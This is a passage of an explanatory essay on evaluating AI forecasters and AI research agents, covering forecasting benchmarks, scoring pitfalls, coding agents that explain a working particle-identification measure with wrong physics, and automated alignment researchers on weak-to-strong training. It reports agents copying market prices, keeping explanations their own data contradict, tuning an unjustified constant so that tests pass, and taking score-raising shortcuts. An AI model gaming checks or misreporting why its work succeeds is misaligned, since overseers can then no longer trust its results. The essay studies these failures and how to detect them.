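| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one more than 90 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

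In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A system from Cassi AI was the first to rank above them on market questions. In September, AI forecasters took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

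The ForecastBench comparison is the weaker of the two comparisons with experts, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and the newer AI systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts for how hard each question was but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, also objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they usually do better in teams. The Metaculus tournaments avoid using old forecasts by giving both teams the same new questions.

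### What a live test prevents

A live test can take months, so researchers often run backtests instead. They try to restrict a model to information from before some past date and ask it about events after that date. The answers already exist, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways those answers can leak to the model.

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A forecaster who sees that question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that, for reasons like this, at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published data set and at least 10 per cent in another needed no forecasting.

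Search engines also leak later information. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, returned prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Even if the pages were old, the search engine probably ranked them using what people cared about later.

A model's knowledge may also extend past the cutoff date its developer gives. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023. But when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They could not rule out a guess, because newspapers had reported in October that the two might meet.

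A live test prevents all these leaks, because nobody knows the outcome when the model makes its forecast. Paleka and colleagues call it the gold standard but describe other problems it does not solve.

### Copying the market price

People may have been betting on a question for years before it resolves, and an AI forecaster that finds the betting page can copy its odds. Since May 2023, for example, users of the website Manifold have bet on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explained their reasoning.

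Suppose a market gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and only the first two happen. The market's Brier scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.04, an average of about 0.047. An agent that copies the prices gets the same average without analysing anything. That is far better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. If an agent that did its own analysis would have scored about as well, the likelihood ratio for "this agent analysed the evidence" is close to 1.

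This has happened on ForecastBench, where some models receive a recent market price with each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched those prices exactly. At the time, GPT-4.5 led the AI models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get on ForecastBench by copying the price given in the prompt. ForecastBench now reports scores on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent scores 50. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored 70.9, and three quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no higher. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all their advantage over always answering 50 per cent came from the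 price, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Both had access to the prices too, so only the 5 or 6 points above the copying score suggest skill of their own. Paleka and colleagues recommend letting models see the market's forecasts and measuring this margin directly.

By that standard, the models of 2025 showed little skill. On 1,367 events, Yang and colleagues found an average Brier score of 0.187 for market prices and 0.184 for GPT-5, the best of the five models they highlighted. The difference is smaller than the margin of error on either score. Using GPT-5's forecasts to bet a dollar on every market would have returned about 94 cents per dollar.

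A good independent forecast will often be close to a good price, so a close match doesn't prove that the forecaster copied the price. Withholding the price is a better check, though an agent with web access may still find it.

### Questions that resolve together

Many questions in a test can depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and the economy in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the 2024 presidential election.

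In an extreme case, all 20 questions on a test resolve "yes" if the Republicans win and "no" if the Democrats win. A forecaster who thinks the election is even answers 0.5 every time and scores 0.25 whoever wins. A bold forecaster who treats a Republican victory as certain scores either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5, which is twice as bad. But if another bold forecaster treats a Democratic victory as certain, one of the two will always beat the forecaster who answered 0.5. That top forecaster made only one guess, with a one in two chance of being right, but will seem to have guessed 20 separate answers correctly, which has a chance of about one in a million.

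The Brier score favours honesty on average, but giving the prize or the attention to whoever scores best in a single period weakens that incentive. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. Paleka and colleagues do not know whether AI forecasters do the same. They suggest testing over several separate periods and moving the forecast dates too, so that any one election affects only one period.

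Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* may describe a real case of linked errors. Human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Some experts think forecasters made one large mistake about the speed of progress, which affected their answers to many questions. If so, counting each wrong answer separately exaggerates the evidence against their methods. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who happened to expect fast progress could get a long list of successes from one correct belief.

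### Which questions the score reflects

As with weather forecasts, a good average score is mainly evidence that a forecaster does well on the most common kinds of question. In one ForecastBench question set that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflict and unrest. In the test by Yang and colleagues, 76 per cent of the events were in sport, though they found similar patterns after weighting the categories more equally.

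The Brier score also gives rare events little weight. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events that have an even chance of happening and 50 about events with a 5 per cent chance. The first forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 0.5 on the rest, for an average score of 0.125. The second gives every rare event a 5 per cent chance but averages 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the even-chance questions, for an overall score of about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, although someone preparing for disasters would much rather have the first.

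Calibration, the match between forecast probabilities and how often events happen, has a different weakness. Suppose 100 cardinals are choosing one of themselves as pope. Giving each a 1 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who will win. A better-informed forecaster might give five front-runners 10 per cent each and everyone else about 0.5 per cent. If one of the five wins, this forecaster looks miscalibrated, because 20 per cent of the front-runners became pope, not 10 per cent. The Brier score, where lower is better, still favours the informed forecaster, by about 0.0085 to 0.0099.

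### Luck among many forecasters

Someone who guesses the answers to ten independent yes-or-no questions with even odds has a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of getting all ten right. Among 1,000 such guessers, the expected number of perfect records is 1,000/1,024, or about one. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.62

If one of the 1,000 has real skill and gets each question right with probability 0.9, the chance that somebody has a perfect record rises only to about 0.75. A perfect record is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to appear in a group with one skilled forecaster as in a group with none.

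A second test of the winner is much more informative. The skilled forecaster would get all ten new questions right about 35 per cent of the time and a guesser about 0.1 per cent of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 357. The organisers must choose the winner before the new questions resolve and must report the result whatever it is.

Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 had done significantly worse than the price and none had done significantly better. Without the correction, two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, did significantly better. Dominus estimates that luck alone would have produced about two such results.

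Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi still deserve attention because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark as a standard of comparison. It is less convincing for Cassi, which people had singled out because it was already leading on many of the same questions.

Large winnings can also come from luck. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the site's history. A gambler who staked everything each time on a fair double-or-nothing bet would need about 16 wins in a row to do that, and about 15 in a million such gamblers would succeed. The developer's return is much better evidence of skill if it came from thousands of small, separate bets than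 from a few large ones.

### The reasons forecasters give

AI forecasters usually explain their forecasts in writing, which may make the forecasts more persuasive to readers. The main benchmarks don't score these explanations. Yang and colleagues had every model write a short explanation and kept them all for later analysis, but ranked the models only on their probabilities. Metaculus repeats a developer's account of how its spring 2026 winner searches the news and combines several models, but says it does not endorse any part of the account as the cause of the bot's success.

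The Financial Times tested an AI forecaster on US interest-rate decisions and found that it did about as well as the market. According to Good Judgment, the system wrote in its explanation of one forecast that it had relied heavily on trackers of market prices. That explanation was informative because it suggested that the system's accuracy came largely from the market.

Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, compared reasoning with behaviour more directly. It recorded 56 agents betting on 103 matches at the football World Cup. In 24 per cent of bets, the agent acted against the outcome its own reasoning most supported. Such a bet can be reasonable, although Stair AI treats it as a mistake. If an agent thinks the favourite has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the market says 70 per cent, a bet against the favourite that pays $1 costs about 30 cents and is worth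 40 by the agent's own estimate. Stair AI also found that 68 per cent of the agents would have made more money by sizing their bets to match their stated probabilities. This is better evidence of a problem, but the figure is uncertain because all the agents bet on the same matches.

Models can also get facts wrong and still forecast fairly well. Yang and colleagues asked models about 100 events that happened before their training data ended. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash said they recognised events in every category, but almost everything they recalled about politics and the weather was false. A forecaster who works with Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that even today's agents sometimes misapply probability, rely too heavily on their own reasoning or miss connections that other forecasters would make. Preseen's agent nevertheless came third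 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup.

Checking the text alone is not enough either. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that an agent can write a coherent series of steps and then reach a conclusion those steps do not support.

Training a model on outcomes could make its reasoning worse. Suppose developers reward a model according to its Brier score on each question. In the example of Alice and Bob, Bob's overconfident forecast scores better than Alice's whenever the event happens, which is 60 per cent of the time. Alice earns the higher average reward over many different questions, but a model that trains repeatedly on a small set can learn to be overconfident. Good and bad reasoning also earn the same reward when they lead to the same probability.

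Paleka and colleagues point out another risk. A model that has trained on who won an election can use that answer on a later training question about who will win the primaries. It then earns a reward for remembering the election result instead of forecasting the primaries. These arguments give developers reason to check for damage, but they do not measure how much there is.

### What a long record can establish

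Most of these worries shrink as the number of questions grows. Over many independent questions, a proper score establishes whether a forecaster is calibrated and has skill, since lucky guesses average out and bold bets lose. In the spring 2026 tournament, the bot team trailed by 1.25 points on 99 questions, with a margin of error of about 3.6. That margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to 1.25 would take about 830 independent questions.

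Much larger samples are possible. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, although the researchers found systematic bias in some very important areas. A long record can therefore establish how good a forecaster's probabilities are on average, and a long record within one subject can do so for that subject.

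A good forecasting record also supports the forecaster's method as a whole, in line with Maher's argument about successful prediction, but the method that produced the record may not be the one in the written explanation. Suppose two agents both give a 70 per cent chance that a central bank will cut interest rates. One worked this out from rising unemployment, while the other copied a market price and then wrote a paragraph about unemployment. If their probabilities always agree, they will have the same score however many questions they answer.

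A bank that only needs the probability can use the second agent just as well, as long as the market exists. But the agent will be much less useful on a question that nobody has bet on. A government that wants to know whether lower unemployment would have prevented the cut should not rely on either agent's paragraph, because neither record tested that claim.

Policy questions are often of this kind. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's late-2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Even a correct answer may not show whether the party's victory would cause a crash, since a weak economy might produce both.

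The institute is now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times, so they can see what the change causes and compare it with the AI's forecast. Forecasting the real world is harder than forecasting a game, but after a real election researchers can't observe what would have happened if another party had won.

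## A coding agent that found a working measure and explained it wrongly

Researchers can also use simulations to test an AI system's explanation, by changing the conditions and seeing whether it still holds. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, did this with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. The agents had to tell two kinds of particle apart by the arrival times of their light. Several gave what Eulig calls a "correct answer, wrong mechanism", finding a measure that worked but explaining it with physics that their own data contradicted.

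### Light from muons and electrons

The task comes from neutrino astronomy. IceCube, a detector at the South Pole, is a cubic kilometre of ice with light sensors frozen into it. A neutrino that hits an atom in the ice can produce a muon or an electron, depending on its type, so physicists want to know which particle made the light they record.

A charged particle gives off Cherenkov light when it moves through ice faster than light does there. A muon emits this light along a straight track, and a 50-gigaelectronvolt (GeV) muon does so for more than 200 metres (Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues, *WavePID*, 2026). Most of the light leaves the track at an angle of 41 degrees (*Calibration and Characterization of the IceCube Photomultiplier Tube*, 2010). An electron instead sets off a shower of secondary particles, which is only 4 to 6 metres long at such energies (*Low Energy Event Reconstruction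 in IceCube DeepCore*, 2022).

The agents had data from a single sensor. Because a muon's light leaves at a fixed angle, only a short stretch of the track sends light straight to the sensor. This direct light arrives first, within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A thin tail follows, consisting of light that scattered in the ice and light from electrons the muon knocked loose along the way. A shower takes up little space, but its light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds, so it lacks this sharp front.

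One way to capture the difference is to measure how many of the photons from a particle arrive soon after the first one:

early fraction = photons arriving within time W of the first ÷ all photons detected

With W at about 1 nanosecond, muons have the higher early fraction when they pass 10 or 20 metres from the sensor. At 25 metres, only about four photons per particle reach the sensor, too few to tell the two kinds apart reliably in a sample of 50.

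Across a whole detector, a compact shower produces something like a sharp pulse, as one might expect, but this does not hold at a single sensor. *Search for neutrino-induced particle showers with IceCube-40* (2013) explains that sensors record most of a shower's light early, while a muon keeps producing light as it moves along. The agents may have applied this familiar fact to a single sensor.

### Four versions of the task

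Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the task 20 times, five times with each of four prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attempted it once with each prompt, for a total of 28 attempts, or episodes. In each episode the agent could run the simulation up to six times. Each run sent 50 muons or 50 electrons, each at 40 GeV, past the sensor at a distance of 10 to 25 metres. The agent then analysed the results and wrote a report without human help.

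Eulig classified an episode as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if the agent's answer held but its explanation failed. The answer held if the agent's method gave the claimed result when rerun on the agent's own data, at the distances it had offered as evidence. The explanation failed if the agent's data contradicted it or if the agent called it general after testing only one or two distances. Episodes in which the agent offered no explanation did not qualify.

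| Prompt | What the agent received | Wrong mechanism, Claude | Wrong mechanism, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The research question and a free choice of distances | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| B | The question, three fixed distances and five steps to follow, including challenging its own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C | The formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
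| D | Two measures to compare and a background passage with a false claim in it | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The total is 4 of 20 for Claude and 3 of 8 for Gemini. None of these answers predicted a withheld outcome. But the simulation can produce new particles at any time, and a measure that separates the two kinds well at 10 metres should also separate new particles at that distance.

None of the five Claude agents with the open-ended prompt discovered the early fraction with a short, fixed window. The other five, which were given the formula, all used it correctly and warned that it was unreliable at 25 metres. If five successes were distributed at random among the ten episodes, all five would fall in the second group only once in 252 times, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference.

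The figure of 0 of 5 for wrong explanations under the five-step prompt is misleading, because four of the five Claude agents didn't explain why their final measure worked. When the prompt told the agents to challenge their conclusions, these four gave up on timing. Three counted photons instead, and one used a statistical classifier.

Four of these five agents had also tried the early fraction only with windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, which hide most of the difference. Two agents correctly described the late light from the electrons that a muon knocks loose. That explanation implies a very short window should work best, but neither agent chose one.

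### Why the relative window worked at 10 metres

The three agents that failed with the open-ended prompt made the same mistake. Each measured early light over a relative window, the first 20 to 25 per cent of the time between a particle's first and last photons. If the photons arrived over 40 nanoseconds, the window was 8 to 10 nanoseconds long. The table compares this measure with the light in the fixed 1-nanosecond window, which Eulig later calculated from the same simulated particles.

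| Window | Distance | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 10 metres | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Relative | 25 metres | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fixed, 1 nanosecond | 10 metres | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Fixed, 1 nanosecond | 17 metres | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The agents saw that electrons scored higher on the relative window at 10 metres and wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper pulse. In the first nanosecond, the muons' share of light is about twice the electrons'. None of the three agents calculated the fixed-window figures, which would have revealed the error.

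The relative window worked because electrons produced more photons than muons. At 10 metres, the median was 114 photons for an electron and 14 for a muon. With more photons, at least one is more likely to arrive very late, and a single late photon lengthens the window for all the others.

This can happen even if the two particles have identical timing. Suppose every photon, whichever particle it comes from, has a 2 per cent chance of arriving very late. The chance that a particle has at least one late photon is then

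electron: 1 − 0.98¹¹⁴ ≈ 0.90

muon: 1 − 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.25

If a late photon stretches the total time from 20 to 100 nanoseconds, a window covering a quarter of that time grows from 5 to 25 nanoseconds and includes nearly all the other photons. Electrons would score higher simply because they leave more photons. At 25 metres both particles leave about four photons, and the difference disappears.

The number of photons affects the fixed window too, because the first photon always falls inside it. That adds about 1/14 to a typical muon's score and 1/114 to an electron's. Leaving the first photon out gives roughly 0.32 for muons and 0.16 for electrons, so muons still score about twice as high. Abbasi and colleagues, who include Eulig, also found that muon light was more concentrated at early times when they measured time from the expected arrival of unscattered light instead of from the first photon.

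A test on new particles at 10 metres would not have exposed the mistake in the agents' explanation. The relative window would pass this test whether electrons had a sharper pulse or only more photons, so the likelihood ratio for that explanation is close to 1. All three agents had noticed the separation fading with distance and correctly limited their claims to the distances where the measure worked.

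### Episode 19

Eulig therefore assesses an agent's honesty separately from whether its explanation is correct. An honest agent admits the limits of its claims and revises them when the evidence contradicts them. Prompt D tested this with a background passage containing two claims. The first, that arrival times should have a larger standard deviation for muons than for electrons, is true at 20 and 25 metres, though the two particles are almost tied at 10. The second, that electrons should have the higher early fraction, is false. All five Claude agents rejected the false claim after looking at their data.

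In episode 19, the agent did this and then chose the spread of arrival times as its best measure. It argued that light from different parts of a muon's long track takes different times to reach the sensor, which gives muons a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. By this reasoning, the difference between muons and electrons should be largest at 10 metres. But in the agent's own table, the spreads at that distance were 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons.

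The agent also dismissed the early fraction, saying that neither particle consistently scored higher. In its table, muons scored higher at all three distances: 0.365 against 0.170 at 10 metres, 0.365 against 0.200 at 20, and 0.363 against 0.338 at 25. The agent was partly right, because the gap at 25 metres is tiny and the order was reversed in 11 of 26 simulated comparisons at that distance. But the early fraction was consistent at 10 and 20 metres, while the agent's preferred measure, the spread, was unreliable at 10.

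Eulig also tested the explanation by removing the latest 5 per cent of each particle's photons. If the length of the track caused the spread, most of the spread should have remained. Instead, the average spread for muons at 10 metres fell from 7.2 nanoseconds to 2.6, so it came mainly from a few late photons. Removing them hardly changed the early fraction.

An agent can even report evidence against its claim and still keep the claim. With the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash also rejected the false belief and chose the spread. It reported that electrons had the larger spread at 25 metres (8.89 nanoseconds against 8.04) and blamed scattering in the ice, but still called the measure robust. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientific agents in eight fields also often fail to use evidence they have gathered.

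### Checking an explanation at another distance

Eulig proposes a regime-shift check, where a regime is a range of conditions, such as distances from the sensor. It has four steps:

1. Find the agent's explanation of why its measure works.
2. Use the explanation to predict which particle will score higher in a nearby regime that the agent did not rely on when it proposed the measure.
3. Look up the data for that regime, or run the simulation once more to get them.
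4. Compare the prediction with the data. If it fails, a person reviews the explanation before anyone accepts claims based on it.

For example, with prompt B, Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that showers make electron light more spread out than muon light at every distance tested. This was true at 10 metres, where the spreads were 5.68 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.73 for muons. But at 20 metres, the agent's own data gave 9.10 for electrons and 10.25 for muons, which contradicts the explanation.

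The regime-shift check flagged four of the seven wrong explanations. The other three were the relative-window cases, where the agents had claimed only that the measure worked at close range. For these, Eulig used a companion check, which recalculates the result with a measure already known to be sound. With that measure, a fixed window, muons came out ahead, which contradicted the agents' explanation. This check is useful for replicating known results, but in new research, people may not yet know the right measure.

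Together the two checks flagged all seven cases, but Eulig designed them after classifying the episodes, so the result does not show how many wrong explanations they would catch in new work. Passing the checks also does not confirm an explanation, because a wrong one may happen to predict correctly in the regime someone picks.

The regime-shift check can also raise false alarms. The correct explanation says that muons have the higher early fraction, but a single comparison at 25 metres would have contradicted it in those 11 of 26 cases. The check also flagged Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanation with prompt D partly by chance. That agent's data at 25 metres contradicted its claim about the spread, but when Eulig combined many runs, muons had the larger spread there, as the agent had claimed. The explanation was still doubtful, because the spread depends heavily on a few late photons. Testing at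 20 metres, where more photons arrive, would make false alarms less likely.

### Wrong explanations that pass withheld tests

Other researchers have seen agents pass a test on withheld outcomes while giving the wrong explanation. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of physics. An agent places particles in a world, watches how they move, and submits a program that predicts their motion and an explanation of the law. The benchmark scores the program on withheld trajectories, and a language model grades the explanation against a human-written rubric.

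*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 31 runs on this benchmark. One agent matched every withheld trajectory to within measurement noise but named the wrong force law. It had experimented only in mild conditions, where the wrong law and the right one give the same motion. Like the network that predicted orbits without Newton's law, it passed because the test included no cases that would distinguish the wrong law from the right one.

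He and colleagues then showed an agent two readings after each experiment: how badly its current law fitted the data so far, and what range of each experimental setting it had covered. They compared two runs in a world with three hidden kinds of particle. Without the readings, the agent's predictions were accurate enough to pass, but its explanation scored 0.4, below the required 0.75. With the readings, the agent decided to test whether the kinds of particle responded differently instead of collecting more of the same data. Its explanation scored 1.0, and its prediction error was about 90 times smaller. Because this is only one pair of runs, it shows that such feedback might help, but not how often.

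The gap between prediction and explanation also appeared in somewhat newer models than Eulig's. When Wiemann and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 more rounds of experiments, its prediction errors kept falling, but its explanations did not improve significantly after the fourth round. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error of the 11 models they tested. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average explanation score, at 0.61, but its lead over GPT-5.5, at 0.59, is within the margin of error.

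A similar problem arose in a real research project. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how Nguyen supervised a coding agent as it wrote software to predict how galaxies cluster. The agent could check its results against an established program's, so the outcomes were not withheld from it. At one stage, two of the nine outputs were off by 1 to 2 per cent. The agent searched for a multiplier for part of a formula and found that 0.27 brought all nine errors below 1 per cent.

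The software now passed every test, but 0.27 did not correspond to anything in the theory. The agent had tuned it to a single set of assumptions about the universe, and Nguyen expected it to give wrong predictions for any other set. Setting the number to zero pushed some errors back above 1 per cent, which showed that it had been compensating for a fault elsewhere. The fault was that the agent had treated a blurring effect as the same in all directions, when it varies with direction. Correcting that took three lines of code, and all nine outputs then passed without a tuned number.

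### When the outcome is enough

Eulig's study shows that agents can make this mistake but not how often they do. It covers one simulation, and a single person classified the episodes after seeing them. The conference abstract of *Position* counts four wrong explanations among the eight Gemini episodes, while the full paper counts three. The difference probably comes from one borderline case, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed almost complete separation at 10 metres although its data showed almost none. The full paper puts that episode in a separate category because both the answer and the explanation were wrong.

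The small samples leave a lot of room for chance. An agent that discovered a sound measure in 45 per cent of runs would still fail five runs in a row about one time in 20. Newer models have since replaced all three that Eulig tested and may do better on this task.

Eulig accepts that testing outcomes is enough when people will use a method under the same conditions as the test. If every particle passed 10 metres from the sensor, a physicist could use the relative window to sort them without knowing why it worked. Nguyen makes a similar point about an AI-built compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The compiler only has to produce correct output, so testing the output is enough.

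The explanation matters once someone uses it to change the method. A physicist who believed that electrons produce the sharper pulse might try to improve the method by replacing the relative window with a fixed one of 1 nanosecond. Muons score higher on that measure, so the physicist would label muons as electrons and electrons as muons.

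## Automated alignment researchers and the transfer of their results

The relative window in Eulig's study separated muons from electrons at 10 metres but not at 25. A method for training AI models can likewise stop working on new data or a larger model. This matters because researchers usually develop methods on small, cheap models and hope to use them on large ones. In two studies from 2026, Anthropic researchers had AI agents invent training methods, then tested whether the methods worked elsewhere. Both studies concern alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.

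### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) proposed studying this problem with two AI models, a small one standing in for the human supervisor and a large one for the more capable system. The small model labels examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train the large model on those labels. The large model may reproduce the mistakes, or it may already be capable enough at the task to outperform the small model.

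They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small model's accuracy, "weak-to-strong" is the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and "strong ceiling" is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60, 65 and 80 per cent, the PGR is (65 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the large model only matched the small model's accuracy, and 1 means it reached the strong ceiling.

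When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. A technique that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 per cent. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot responses people prefer.

### Nine agents and a score of 0.97

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked mainly on the chat preference task, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and a student of 4 billion. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction. The agents shared findings on a forum and could reuse each other's code. They could send predictions as often as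 they liked to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The human score is a modest standard, since two people reached it in a week using four older methods. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a different method, which predicts which of the teacher's labels are correct and trains on those. It did as well as training on correct labels, and sometimes better, in tasks such as quantitative reasoning and strategy games.

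Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. The researchers could adjust the methods' settings but could not add or remove parts. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on judgements the large model made before any training, and these were much poorer for code.

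The 0.94 on mathematics is good evidence that the best method was more than a trick for chat data, because such a trick would probably have failed there. Some runs in the study used shortcuts that raised the score without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified them.

### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a data set about which chat responses are more helpful. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

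Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method. But according to the full write-up, the tested method had scored 0.78 on the original chat task, so the method that scored 0.97 apparently had no production test.

The method that they tried corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the large model's own opinion. Before training, it asks the large model which of two responses is better, using several prompts and both orders. It also estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example. Suppose the teacher prefers response A and is right 70 per cent of the time on such examples, but the large model gives B a 90 per cent chance of being better. The odds in favour of A are then

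(0.7/0.3) × (0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.26

and the method changes the label to B. If the large model gives B only a 55 per cent chance, the odds are (0.7/0.3) × (0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.9 and the label stays as it was.

Wen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the labels effectively. They suspect this is because they had the model choose A or B immediately, and that it might have given clearer answers if it had reasoned first. Anthropic also notes that the researchers tried only one idea, but adds that agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they work with.

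One unsuccessful trial is weak evidence that the agents' methods cannot work at this scale. The earlier score of 0.78 was also weak evidence that this method would, because the method could earn that score as long as the small student had clear preferences, whatever Sonnet 4's preferences were like.

### How repeated scoring turns a holdout into a target

The agents could submit as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues write that their test set was "essentially" a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. The winning method's score on such data tends to be too high.

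One reason is that the winner is partly the luckiest. If k equally good methods each have a true accuracy of p, and the test has n examples, the best score will on average exceed p by about

c × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where c is the average value of the highest of k draws from a standard bell curve. For 150 methods, c is about 2.65. With 200 examples and a true accuracy of 70 per cent, the excess is 2.65 × 0.032, or about 8.6 percentage points. The winner would appear to be about 79 per cent accurate and would fall back to 70 on new examples. The formula assumes that the methods make independent mistakes. Similar methods tend to get the same examples wrong, which makes the excess smaller.

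The other reason is that each score reveals something about the hidden answers. Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows nothing about the subject submits many sheets of coin-flip answers. They reverse every answer on any sheet that scores below half, then combine the sheets by majority vote. The table shows the expected results.

| Sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote | Accuracy on new questions |
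|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 59% | 71% | 50% |
| 501 | 61% | 90% | 50% |

Picking the best answer sheet gains little after the first hundred. Combining all the scores recovers most of the hidden answers, though the person learns nothing that would help with a new question. An agent that revises its method after every score can unintentionally do the same to a lesser degree.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that correcting for many attempts is easy if the list of attempts was fixed beforehand, but that the simple corrections fail when each attempt depends on earlier scores. Their remedy is to release less information about the holdout. One of their algorithms compares a result on the training data with the corresponding result on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise,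 the analyst receives the holdout result with random noise added. The holdout then stays reliable for a very large number of questions, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often.

A simpler remedy is to leave a second holdout unused until the end. Burns and colleagues scored their methods many times during development, but set aside GPT-4 and about half of their language tasks. The mathematics and coding tests served a similar purpose for Wen and colleagues. Repeated scoring may have inflated the 0.97 on chat data by an unknown amount, but the search that produced the method did not use the mathematics and coding data behind the 0.94 and 0.47.

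### Methods for ten alignment failures

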